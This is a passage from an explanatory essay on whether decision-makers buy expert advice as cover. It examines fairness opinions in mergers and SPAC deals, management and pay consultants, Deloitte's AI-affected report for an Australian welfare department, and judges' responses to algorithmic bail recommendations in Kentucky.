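Comparing mergers with and without fairness opinions can mislead, because boards choose whether to obtain one. They may do so when a deal is complicated or hard to value. If such deals tend to disappoint investors anyway, a simple comparison will make the opinions look harmful. Burglar alarms could look harmful for the same reason, because people fit them where burglars are active, so houses with alarms may suffer more burglaries than houses without them.

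Liu looked for something that changed a buyer's chance of obtaining a fairness opinion without changing the quality of the deal. The main American stock exchanges require a company to get shareholder approval before issuing new shares amounting to 20 per cent or more of its existing shares. In 2,768 deals from 1996 to 2011, about a third of buyers had an opinion, and the likelihood jumped by around 64 per cent at that threshold. A buyer that issues 21 per cent should otherwise be much like one that issues 19 per cent, so comparing buyers just above and just below the threshold comes closer to an experiment.

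In another invented example, 100 buyers just below the threshold earn an average return of zero, and 20 of them have an opinion. Another 100 just above it earn an average of 3 per cent, and 80 of them have an opinion. If the 60 extra opinions account for the whole difference in returns, each raised its buyer's return by 3/0.6, or 5 percentage points.

In Liu's ordinary comparison of buyers, fairness opinions went with lower returns for the buyer, as Kisgen and colleagues had found. But at the 20 per cent threshold, above which a share issue requires a vote, opinions went with higher returns for the buyer and a rise of 6 to 7 per cent in the combined value of the two companies. For the typical pair, worth $2.9 billion together, that is at least $174 million. Liu found no effect at 15 and 25 per cent, where no rule applies. Buyers also did not bunch just below 20 per cent, as they would if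 many were adjusting their share issues to avoid a vote.

Liu also gives a reason the ordinary comparison misleads. Buyers that need a vote are usually issuing a lot of shares, which tends to lower their share price for reasons unrelated to the fairness opinion. Investors may suspect that the buyer's managers think the shares are overpriced, and traders who bet on mergers often push the price down as well.

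Crossing the threshold brings a shareholder vote as well as an opinion, and the method cannot separate their effects. Managers who need votes may drop their worst plans or negotiate harder. A gain of $174 million is also a lot to attribute to a document whose conclusion is nearly always the same. Liu's study therefore gives good reason to doubt that opinions harm a buyer's shareholders, but weaker reason to think they help.

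The need for a shareholder vote predicted whether a buyer got a fairness opinion better than anything else Liu examined. When the razor company Gillette bought the battery maker Duracell, for example, it used the opinion to persuade its shareholders to approve the deal. Liu counts this as providing information, but it could equally be substantiating use, since a board has already settled on a deal when it asks shareholders to approve it. Either way, persuasion seems to matter more to buyers than legal protection. Most of the well-known lawsuits were against targets, and only about a third of buyers have an opinion, which is fewer than would have one if it were a routine legal precaution.

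Comparisons of deals with and without a fairness opinion also don't measure the effect of advice the bank gave before the opinion. The oilfield services company Baker Hughes hired Goldman Sachs in August 2008 to advise on buying a competitor, BJ Services. The bank presented a preliminary analysis in July 2009 and gave its formal opinion that August, just before the deal was announced. If the bank changed the directors' minds, it probably did so well before it gave that opinion.

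The share of targets that obtained a second opinion rose from 7 per cent early in the period Liu studied to 25 per cent later. The practice was most common in large deals and in buyouts by managers, where directors' loyalties are most in doubt. Liu estimates that multiple opinions raised target shareholders' returns by around 30 per cent. It is hard to believe that one extra opinion has so large an effect, and the estimate does not rely on a sharp threshold.

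### What the valuations reveal

Cain and Denis (2013), in *Information Production by Investment Banks*, found that banks working for buyers overestimated what targets were worth, significantly more than banks working for targets did. But when a target's fairness opinion became public, share prices moved in line with the gap between the bank's valuation and the offer.

*The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, Cain's earlier study of deals from 1998 to 2005, found that the buyer's shares tended to do better around the date the opinion appeared if the target's bank had valued the company above the offer price. For example, if a buyer has offered $50 a share and the document shows that the target's own bank thought $60 was reasonable, investors learn that the buyer may be getting a bargain. Investors in these deals already knew about the merger by then, so they were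 probably reacting to something in the document.

Investors may have been reacting to the managers' forecasts, on which banks usually rely, rather than to the bank's own judgement. This matters for the question of cover because directors can ask their managers for forecasts at any time. Investors can therefore learn a great deal from a valuation that gives the board very little new information.

In *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, a 2019 study of deals from 2006 to 2016, Shaffer checked banks' valuations of target companies against later events. Normally nobody can see how a target would have done on its own once its buyer has absorbed it, so Shaffer used a few deals that collapsed unexpectedly after the valuations had come out, usually because of regulators. Over the following months and years, the targets that banks had valued more highly outperformed the others, even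 after allowing for the premium each had lost. In completed deals, the valuations also helped to predict what the target was worth to its buyer.

The collapsed deals are few, but they are the best evidence that these valuations contain information. Shaffer suggests that the banks may have had private information about the companies, or that careful valuation sometimes reveals what the market has missed. If the second explanation is right, directors could have learned something new from the valuations.

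### Adjusting the answer to fit the price

Shaffer also tested the old accusation that banks work backwards from the agreed price. Theory and industry practice give a fair idea of what the discount rate should be, so Shaffer estimated a normal rate for each target and measured how far the bank's rate departed from it. When the negotiated premium was 5 percentage points lower, banks set the discount rate about 0.1 percentage point higher on average.

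In the earlier table, a company with a discount rate of 10 per cent and growth of 3 per cent was worth 100/0.07, or 1,429. Raising the discount rate by a tenth of a point, to 10.1 per cent, reduces the value to 100/0.071, or 1,408, a fall of about 1.4 per cent. Shaffer puts the typical effect in real valuations at about 1.5 percentage points of premium.

For a company whose shares trade at $100, the bank's valuation would be about $1.50 lower if the negotiated price were $130 instead of $135. A bank that merely copied the price would lower its valuation by the full $5, so the average adjustment is about 30 per cent of complete rationalisation. The estimate depends on having the right normal rate. The journal version, *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?*, separates catering to managers from legitimate disagreements over value and still finds evidence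 of catering.

The clearest evidence of cover concerns lawsuits. *Strategic valuations in M&A fairness opinions*, presented by Verdi, uses a regulatory change that affected the risk of merger litigation. When the risk was high, targets' banks produced lower valuations, mainly in deals where managers' interests were most likely to conflict with those of outside shareholders. A low valuation makes the agreed price look generous. Lower valuations were also associated with fewer appraisal suits, in which shareholders ask a court to decide what their shares were worth, and with lower premiums. If the link with premiums is causal, this protection from lawsuits left shareholders with less money for their shares.

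Legal pressure may sometimes improve valuations. Shaffer found that the bias in discount rates had declined in recent years, and thinks this is probably because a Delaware court criticized Goldman Sachs's after-the-fact valuations in *Southern Peru*, after examining how the bank reached its numbers. Although the general threat of a lawsuit gives banks a reason to aim low, they have a reason to be careful if a judge may check their calculations.

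Biased valuations can still be useful. In *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012), a university press release, Cain compares the valuations to stock analysts' share recommendations, which are usually a little too optimistic. A reader can adjust every recommendation down slightly and then compare them.

The correction works only if the bias is roughly constant. If banks undervalue every target by 10 per cent, readers can still tell which targets are worth more. But suppose banks undervalue a target by 20 per cent when its managers have a conflict of interest and are accurate otherwise. Two companies worth $100 million each would be valued at $80 million and $100 million, and a reader who raised both figures by the average error would still undervalue the conflicted company. Verdi's results suggest that the bias does vary this way, so the correction may fail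 in the deals where shareholders most need it.

Fees explain less of the bias than critics expected. Cain and Denis found no relation between a valuation's accuracy and whether the bank's fee depended on completing the deal. Calomiris and Hitscherich (2007), in *Banker Fees and Acquisition Premia for Targets in Cash Tender*, found that targets did not get higher premiums when more of their bank's fee was fixed. They also found no sign that earlier business with buyers had corrupted the target's bank. But a bank on a fixed fee still wants managers to hire it again, so these results do not show that banks are independent of managers.

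Banks can also give clients the answer they want without distorting anything. Kroll, which sells fairness opinions, defends the width of the valuation ranges in them. In deals worth $10 billion or more, it found that discounted cash flow analyses gave an average range of 78 to 106 per cent of the offer. These ranges are much narrower than the assumptions in the earlier table would allow. Even so, a bank using the average range to assess a $10 billion offer could have called $7.8 billion fair.

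### Opinions in SPAC mergers

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) has cash but no business. Its founders, called sponsors, sell shares to the public, usually at $10 each, and promise to merge with a private company within about two years. The merger turns the private company into a listed one. When the sponsors find a target, public shareholders can keep their shares or return them for $10 plus interest. If there is no merger, they all get their money back.

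A merger is therefore fair to public shareholders, in financial terms, only if their shares will be worth at least $10 afterwards. The sponsors typically receive a fifth of the SPAC's shares for almost nothing, and those shares become worthless if no merger takes place. A merger that leaves the shares worth $5 is a heavy loss for public shareholders but still a large profit for the sponsors.

Tuch (2023), in *Fairness Opinions and SPAC Reform*, uses a simplified example to show why the usual kind of opinion cannot establish whether public shareholders get $10 of value per share. A SPAC sells one million shares at $10 and gives its sponsor another 250,000. It then buys a company worth $40 million by issuing four million new shares, which both sides agree to value at $10. This is a good deal for the SPAC, because each of its shares had only $8 of cash behind it. But the combined company is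 worth $50 million and has 5.25 million shares, or about $9.52 each, so public shareholders would have done better to take back their $10.

For the SPAC's public shareholders to break even, the target would have to be worth $42.5 million. An ordinary buyer's opinion covers only whether the target is worth the $40 million price, so an adviser can truthfully call the deal fair to the SPAC even if those shareholders lose money. The shortfall was often larger in practice. In one group of mergers from 2019 and 2020, the median SPAC had $5.70 of cash behind each share. A merger can create enough value to close such a gap, for instance if the sponsors bring valuable expertise, but an adviser would have to estimate that gain.

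SPACs rarely bought fairness opinions before two legal developments in early 2022. In January, a Delaware court let shareholders of a SPAC that had merged with MultiPlan pursue their claims under a strict test of fairness. On 30 March the SEC, the American securities regulator, proposed requiring every SPAC to state whether it reasonably believed its merger was fair to public shareholders. One prominent law firm said this amounted to requiring a fairness opinion. Of the mergers announced before the court's decision, 13 per cent had a fairness opinion, compared with 11 of the 18 announced after the SEC's proposal. Eighteen is a small number, but the timing is what one would expect if boards wanted protection.

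Tuch read all 59 opinions from the 387 SPAC mergers completed between the start of 2019 and the start of 2023. Every one found the deal fair, but they differed on whom it was fair to.

| The opinion called the deal fair to | Number of opinions |
|---|---|
| The SPAC | 45 |
| Its public shareholders | 6 |
| Its shareholders in general | 5 |
| Nobody in particular | 2 |
| The target, apparently by mistake | 1 |

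In most of the letters, therefore, the advisers avoided the $10 question by answering a different one, and many letters stated that they did not consider the position of shareholders. Of the six that claimed to address public shareholders, five contained no analysis to support the claim. One adviser, King Kee, compared the target with similar companies and valued it at between $4.26 million and $1.63 billion, a more than 380-fold range. It concluded that the valuation seemed fair and reasonable.

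The exception came from Barclays, which advised on the merger that took the electric car maker Polestar public. Barclays estimated the value of the combined company and the share of it that public shareholders would own. From these figures, Tuch calculates that each public share would be worth at least $13.60. Even this analysis was incomplete, because it assumed that nobody would ask for their money back, but it did address the right question.

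Barclays was the only major investment bank to write one of the 59 fairness opinions. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and others earned fees from many of the same mergers in other roles and left the opinions to smaller firms, whose median fee was $450,000. Tuch thinks the large banks may have feared for their reputations. They may also have feared lawsuits, or sponsors may have preferred advisers who asked fewer questions.

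The SEC predicted that its proposal would lead SPACs to obtain more fairness opinions, and it cited Liu's research on ordinary mergers as evidence that a buyer's opinion can help shareholders. SPACs did obtain more opinions, but the benefit found in ordinary mergers did not appear in SPAC deals. An opinion can reduce shareholders' uncertainty only if it addresses what they are uncertain about.

The SEC's final rules, adopted in January 2024, dropped the requirement to declare a merger fair. Instead, if the law where a SPAC is incorporated requires its board to determine whether the merger is advisable and in shareholders' best interests, the SPAC must disclose that determination. A SPAC must also disclose any outside fairness opinion it received. If SPACs had been buying opinions mainly to satisfy the SEC, they should have bought fewer after that. But Delaware's courts still gave them a reason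 to buy opinions, since a judge in a 2023 case had twice remarked on the lack of one.

### When an opinion is worth reading

A target's fairness opinion is more useful to shareholders than a buyer's. Valuations from the target's side have been more accurate on average, and they are the ones that have moved share prices and predicted later performance. The main exception is when the target's managers stand to gain personally from the deal, as in a buyout.

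Publishing the valuation matters more than publishing the verdict. Readers learn almost nothing from a letter that says only "fair", because nearly all of them say it. The ranges, forecasts and discount rates vary from deal to deal, and outsiders can compare them with those in other deals. King Kee's range was in a public filing, where any shareholder deciding whether to take back $10 could have seen it. Disclosure helps only people who look at the numbers and know which question to use them to answer.

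An adviser's strong reputation is a better sign of a reliable fairness opinion than a fixed fee. Cain and Denis found that leading banks valued targets more accurately than less prestigious ones, and most leading banks would not sign fairness opinions for SPAC mergers. But a strong reputation does not guarantee a reliable opinion, since the judge in *Southern Peru* criticised Goldman Sachs.

None of these signs shows whether directors used the advice. Every study here starts from opinions that boards had already obtained, usually for deals they had already negotiated, and a board can ignore even an excellent valuation. Better evidence would come from the months before the opinion letter. Banks often present their analysis to the board several times during the negotiations, as happened at Baker Hughes, and researchers could check whether boards raised their demands or dropped deals after an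 unfavourable presentation.

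## Management consultants hired to back a decision

Management consultants advise on almost anything an executive or minister controls, including job cuts, mergers and new computer systems. Critics have long suspected that many clients make the decision first and then pay a consultancy to recommend it.

### The charge and the consultants' reply

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, and Rosie Collington, then a doctoral student there, are among the best-known critics of consultancies. In Social Europe's *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism* (2023), they argued that growing reliance on big consultancies "obfuscates the effects of political and corporate actions". The publisher's summary of their book *The Big Con* describes the firms as "advisors, legitimators and outsourcers". Some of their examples concern poor work rather than legitimation, such as their criticism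 of consultancies for France's slow start to Covid-19 vaccination. McKinsey's work on Australia's net-zero strategy is closer to legitimation, because critics saw it as an attempt to protect the fossil-fuel industry.

The historian Christopher McKenna traces the use of consultants for protection to the 1930s. His *The world's newest profession* describes how the leading firms expanded after changes in American regulation in that decade. In a passage quoted in The CFO's *Pass the buck* (2006), he wrote that boards "shrewdly marshalled the legitimacy of professional opinion" to reduce their potential liability. Today's boards buy fairness opinions from banks for much the same reason. But the timing of the firms' expansion doesn't by itself establish that boards wanted protection, because stricter rules also give directors more reason to find out what is happening in their companies.

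People who think clients want cover disagree about whether consultants provide it. Rory Sutherland, an advertising executive, said in The Spectator's *Mariana Mazzucato and Rory Sutherland* that if famous consultancies make a mess, "everybody blames them but not you". Mazzucato replied that governments get blamed all the time.

Consultants partly accept the charge that they are hired to back a decision. For *What Does Consulting Do?* (2025), Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer surveyed 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants, most of them senior. Respondents could agree with more than one view of what consultants do.

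| View of consultants | Academics who agreed | Consultants who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| They improve productivity and help firms grow | 51% | 79% |
| They mainly lend legitimacy to tough decisions that managers want to carry out anyway | 64% | 52% |
| They cut costs and shift income from workers to managers and shareholders | 45% | 10% |

Half the consultants agreed with the second statement, though 37 people are a small sample. One wrote that clients use consultants to reach agreed conclusions faster and "sell them more convincingly to stakeholders". Another said that the recommendations are often not new to the client's staff, and that consultants help by presenting them coherently to the people in charge. If so, finding a consultant's proposal in an older internal memo does not prove that the client wanted cover, because a middle manager may have had the idea long before the chief executive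 took it seriously.

Consultants also offer time, since they can work on one project while the client's managers run the business. Source Global Research, which analyses the consulting industry, argues that clients judge consultants at least as much by what they gain personally, such as "internal kudos", as by the economic value to their organisation.

### What happened to Belgian firms

Consultancies rarely publish lists of their clients, so researchers have struggled to check these claims. Bijnens and colleagues used Belgian tax records for 2002 to 2023 to identify the clients of ten large strategy consultancies. Companies in Belgium must report each year how much they sold to every other Belgian company, above a small threshold. The researchers left out Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which earn most of their money from audit and tax work.

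They then looked for firms that suddenly began to spend heavily on consulting. A firm qualified if it spent at least €50,000 in a year and at least three times its average over the previous three years. The main analysis covered 296 such firms. On average, their spending rose to about €600,000 in the first year, or 3 per cent of payroll. Fewer than 40 per cent were still buying consulting a year later.

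The researchers compared the clients with firms that had never hired any of the ten consultancies. They weighted these firms so that their average followed the same path as the clients over the four years before the consultants arrived. They set the weights separately for each starting year and broad sector.

In the five years after the consulting began, value added per worker rose by 3.6 per cent relative to the comparison group. Value added is a firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to about 7 per cent. Employment fell by about 2.5 per cent and total value added rose by about 1 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

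Average wages rose by 2.7 per cent. Dismissals increased slightly, but workers' share of the firm's income did not fall and profit margins did not improve. This is evidence against the view that consultants mainly help owners take money from workers, although average wages can also rise when lower-paid people leave. The productivity gains tended to be larger in initially less productive firms.

### Why better productivity does not settle the question

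If consultants only endorsed what managers would have done anyway, a firm that hired them would perform slightly worse than it would have without them, because of the fee. The gains found in Belgium are therefore evidence that consultants do more than legitimize decisions.

The Belgian results do not rule out that firms hired consultants to back decisions already made, because the comparison firms may have had no plans to reorganise. For example, managers of a company with 1,000 workers and €100 million of value added might decide on a reorganisation that will cut 25 jobs and raise value added by 1 per cent, then hire consultants to endorse it. Value added per worker would rise from €100,000 to €101 million divided by 975, or about €103,600. This 3.6 per cent gain would match the one in the Belgian study, even though the consultants contributed nothing. Bijnens and colleagues warn that their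 estimates may partly reflect which firms choose to hire consultants and when.

An endorsement can also make a reorganisation possible. If unions or rival managers would have blocked the job cuts without a consultancy's backing, the consultants raised productivity by lending authority to a decision already made, which would be a substantiating use of advice. The results fit less well with the idea that firms typically hire consultants to cover for bad decisions, because bad decisions should have left the clients worse off.

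In a trial in Mexico, researchers rather than managers decided which firms would be offered consultants, so managers' existing plans cannot explain the results. According to Kellogg Insight, the firms offered consultants became more productive within a year than a control group of 282 companies. Over the next five years, the average firm that received consulting increased its staff by 57 per cent, while the control group stayed about the same size. Consultants' knowledge can evidently help firms, but the trial involved small and medium-sized businesses, which may have more to learn than the large companies that usually hire strategy consultants.

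Firms that consultancies turn away could provide a better test. Half the consultants in the survey named conflicts of interest, such as already working for a competitor, as a reason for refusing clients. A refused client presumably had much the same plans as an accepted one. If it went ahead without consultants and gained as much, the consultants' knowledge probably added little. Bijnens and colleagues considered this approach but could not obtain systematic records of refusals.

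Their study also excludes government bodies, financial firms and companies mostly owned by the state. It therefore provides no evidence about ministries, which are central to Mazzucato and Collington's argument.

### Consultants who advise on executive pay

Boards often hire a consultant to advise on how much to pay the chief executive. The consultancy may also sell the company other services, such as running its employee benefits, and the chief executive can influence whether the consultancy keeps that business. A consultancy that recommends modest pay might lose business worth far more than its fee for the advice. The board can show shareholders an expert's recommendation for whatever it decides to pay.

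*Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels* recounts that from December 2006, American companies had to name their pay consultants in the documents they send to shareholders before a vote. A House of Representatives committee then investigated the largest American companies, the Fortune 250. Its 2007 report, *Conflicts of Interest Among Executive Compensation Consultants*, found that the median chief executive's salary was 67 per cent higher at companies whose consultants had the largest conflicts than at companies without conflicted consultants. More than two-thirds of the companies with conflicted consultants did not disclose the conflict, and in 30 cases the company told shareholders that the consultant was "independent".

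The consultants may not have caused the difference in salaries. If large companies paid $1.5 million and smaller ones $900,000, and only the large ones bought other services from their pay consultants, the same 67 per cent gap would appear even if no consultant had raised anyone's pay. A weak board might also overpay its chief executive and tolerate a conflicted adviser, without the adviser having caused the overpayment. A fair comparison needs companies of similar size with similarly strong boards.

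In 2009 the SEC required companies to disclose what they paid a pay consultant for pay advice and for other services. Companies that bought only pay advice did not have to disclose the fees, according to Guerdon Associates' *Remuneration consultants and CEO pay increases*. *Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay?* (Chu, Faasse and Rau, 2018) examines how companies changed consultants in response, and its subtitle calls the rule a "separating device". Such a rule can separate boards that want honest advice from boards that want cover, which may otherwise hire the same consultancy and look identical. Once shareholders can see the fees, keeping a conflicted consultant becomes more embarrassing, and boards have to choose whether to do so.

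Many American companies did switch, and the number of firms that advised only on pay grew greatly, according to Guerdon Associates, itself a pay consultancy. Some founders of the new firms had worked for the large consultancies. A similar Australian rule in 2011 did not have this effect, which Guerdon attributes to a narrow definition in the law. The American response suggests that some boards had relied on shareholders not knowing about the conflicts. But a specialist firm still wants the client to hire it again, and switching consultants does not show that pay became more reasonable.

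The SEC (2012) later told stock exchanges to require independent directors on pay committees and made companies disclose their consultants' conflicts of interest. Deborah Lifshey of the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer told Treasury & Risk (2012) that committees increasingly wanted a yearly letter from their consultant certifying its independence. Such a letter may prompt a consultancy to look for conflicts, but it also gives directors another document to show critics.

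### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises people on welfare who fail to meet requirements such as looking for work. The contract was worth A$440,000, and Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found that some of the report's references did not exist. Accounting Times credits Paul Karp of the Australian Financial Review with the first news story. Letters released by DEWR (2025) show that on 22 August the department sent Deloitte a journalist's query based on the concerns of "a welfare academic". The query listed two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed she had never written them, and a journal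 article that apparently did not exist. Emails in another DEWR release (2025) show that a further query followed on 27 August. Deloitte had also quoted a federal judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that contained neither those paragraphs nor the quoted words.

The department had already missed a chance to find the errors. On 1 July its staff sent Deloitte a list of problems with the draft's footnotes and layout, including broken links and misplaced page numbers, but they had not noticed the invented works.

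On 2 September Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Six days later DEWR complained that Deloitte had never told it AI was the cause. It asked Deloitte to refund the last instalment of A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the contract. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Deloitte would give a partial refund. DEWR published a corrected version on 3 October, and Deloitte's chief executive apologised in a letter (2025) on 14 October. By December the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

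The errors are evidence of careless work by Deloitte and weak checking by the department. They are weaker evidence that nobody at the department read the report, because officials can study a report's recommendations without looking up its footnotes. Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis and Deloitte had not disclosed this at first, according to PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. This dispute over whether the department should have relied on the report doesn't establish whether it did.

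In *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence*, the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, called the review an attempt to protect the department. It objected that the review's scope excluded inconsistencies in how employment service providers suspended payments.

The report was nevertheless critical of the client. Brookes, in *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*, reported that its international comparison made the Australian system look unusually punitive. A department that wanted only reassurance would probably not have welcomed this. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) states that the department took immediate steps on the urgent actions Deloitte had identified. In August 2026 the department was still making changes in response to reviews of the system, according to Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted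 Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, had also investigated, and there was a separate legal review, so Deloitte's report may not have prompted the changes.

The department had taken some of its most important steps before the report existed. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, it stopped one type of payment cancellation on 24 September 2024, more than two months before it hired Deloitte. It paused further penalties on 21 March 2025, about three months before Deloitte issued its first formal findings in June. But Deloitte was already at work by March and may have told officials about problems before writing them down.

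The department also used the review to reassure the public. Region reported that when the department published the corrected version in October, its secretary, Natalie James, cited the review as part of the work to ensure that decisions were lawful. By then the report offered little cover, since DEWR had told Deloitte in September that the errors put both organisations' reputations at risk.

### What contracts and dates can show

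A consulting contract can show whether the client had made a decision before seeking advice. DEWR asked Deloitte whether its system was operating as intended, and Deloitte could have answered no. A contract for "a plan to cut 500 jobs" would show that the client had already decided to cut jobs. The client might use the consultants to justify the number but still rely on them to choose which jobs to cut, so each part of a decision needs to be examined separately. The contract's exclusions also matter, because a client can avoid an unwelcome finding by keeping the subject out of the review.

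Payment terms help show whether a recommendation reflects the client's wishes. Consultants who earn a share of any savings have their own reason to recommend cuts, even when the client has not already decided on them.

Dates can reveal more than the report itself about whether a client hired consultants before or after deciding. If a ministry includes the savings from a merger in its budget in March and hires consultants to assess the merger in May, it had probably made up its mind first. Successive drafts can show whether the consultants began with several options and whether the client asked them to remove any. The Belgian tax records give only yearly totals, so researchers would instead need to match dated contracts with board minutes and announcements to staff.

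Formal records can still be misleading about whether the advice or the decision came first. A chief executive might settle on a merger privately in spring, hire consultants in summer and ask the board to approve it in autumn. The minutes would show a recommendation followed by a decision. Only earlier emails or the memories of the chief executive's staff could show that the decision came first.

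## Judges and risk scores: algorithmic advice as cover

Dates and contracts can suggest whether a client had made up its mind before hiring consultants, but not what it would have done without them. American bail courts offer better evidence, because judges there make thousands of similar decisions, and in 2011 Kentucky changed the advice its judges received. A simple algorithm had estimated each defendant's risk for years, and the state added a recommendation about what to do. The judges still made the final decision, whereas Ofqual's model set exam grades directly.

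### A bail decision and its mistakes

After an arrest, a judge decides on what terms the defendant can leave jail before trial. The judge may require a deposit, called money bail, or release the defendant without one. American judges are supposed to choose the lightest conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public. In an example from McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay, and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

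A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear in court, or by jailing someone who would have done neither. Only the first mistake is visible, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 defendants would commit a crime or miss court if released. Releasing all 100 would produce 10 mistakes, any of which could make the news, while jailing all 100 would produce 90 mistakes that no one could identify. Judges who worry about their reputations therefore have a reason to be harsh.

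### What changed in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Kentucky's algorithm was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a defendant charged with a new offence while another case was pending received seven points, and one without a verified local address received two. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court employee described the case to the judge by phone and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

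In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Following the recommendation would have been a large change, since about 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail.

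Albright studied more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the method of calculating risk did not change. She left out many minor offences because the same law required police to stop making arrests for them, which would have changed the mix of defendants.

Her simplest comparison is between cases that gained a recommendation and high-risk cases, which did not. The share of lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 per cent in the first group, with no similar increase in high-risk cases.

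Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points were much like those with 14, but after June 2011 only those with 13 came with a recommendation. They also had a "moderate" label instead of a "high" one, and were less likely to have a previous felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, so she subtracted the earlier gap in leniency from the later one to remove their effect.

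| Cut-off | Gap in lenient decisions before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges were lenient in 16 per cent of cases with 14 points, so the change of 6.2 percentage points at the higher cut-off is about 40 per cent of that starting level. But part of the change might come from the prediction itself. The law required judges to consider risk levels, which they had previously been free to ignore, so some judges may have been hearing them for the first time.

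Albright used the lower cut-off to estimate how often that happened. Defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation, so the gap there should reflect only the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. At the higher cut-off, the label's full effect could be at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. If the label was new to judges in a fifth of cases, it could explain at most 1.6 points of the change. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40 per cent.

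This range allows for uncertainty about the labels but not for chance variation in the data. The estimates from before the law use less than three months of cases and are noisier than the later ones. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, put the increase for cases near the cut-off at 50 per cent. According to Albright's December 2025 CV, a journal had asked her to revise the paper, so the figure could change again.

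### Why a recommendation might make judges more lenient

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release. Albright calls this "reputational cover" in the 2024 version.

Her model works roughly as follows. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will misbehave if released, and *M* the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let *j* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge demands money bail when

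*p* × *M* > *j* × *D*.

With invented values of *M* = 40, *j* = 0.5 and *D* = 8, the judge demands money bail from anyone whose risk is above 10 per cent. If a recommendation to release lowers *M* to 25, the threshold rises to 16 per cent. Defendants between 10 and 16 per cent now go home without paying, although the judge's estimate of their risk hasn't changed. The fall in *M* is the saving *s* in the earlier model of cover. That model assumed the decision-maker would never change her plan, so the saving could affect only whether she asked for advice, whereas here it affects what she decides.

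By the same reasoning, a recommendation to jail someone should make leniency riskier for officials. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

### Other explanations

The strongest part of Albright's study is her evidence that judges were not simply learning defendants' risk levels. As a further check, she looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

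But a judge can learn more from a recommendation than from a risk level. "Moderate" meant only that a defendant was riskier than a "low" one, and judges did not know what chance of misconduct the label implied. A judge might reasonably infer from the law that moderate-risk defendants were safer than she had thought. That inference is less plausible for defendants with no risk factors, whom judges already knew to be safe, so it probably explains only part of the result.

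The possibility that judges followed the recommendation to save effort is harder to rule out. After June 2011, judges had to give a reason if they wanted money bail, but not if they accepted the recommendation. Giving a reason took only a few words, but even that could have mattered when each decision took only minutes. The recommendation may also have worked as a default, which people tend to accept unless they have a reason not to. Neither effect can have been overwhelming, since judges continued to demand money bail in more than half of all cases.

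Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature. A judge who thinks elected lawmakers should set bail policy would become more lenient even if nobody could blame her for a mistake. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York City routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. Those judges were using a law to deflect blame, but they had to obey it, while a judge can ignore a recommendation.

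Even a judge who doesn't care about her reputation might regret a mistake more if she had gone against advice than if she had followed it. She would then make the same decisions as a judge seeking cover, but to avoid regret rather than blame.

Albright's results are therefore consistent with cover but do not establish it. The abstract on her employer's website is more cautious than the 2024 paper, attributing the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort or regret. A better test would compare judges who face different amounts of public scrutiny. If judges want cover, the recommendation should have the largest effect on those approaching a contested election, whereas giving a reason such as "flight risk" takes equally little effort in any year.

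There is some evidence that scrutiny affects judges' decisions. Albright cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant, who was out on release, for a violent crime. The arrest gave the judges no information about the defendants in front of them, but it probably reminded them of the possible consequences of a visible mistake.

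### Black and white defendants with the same score

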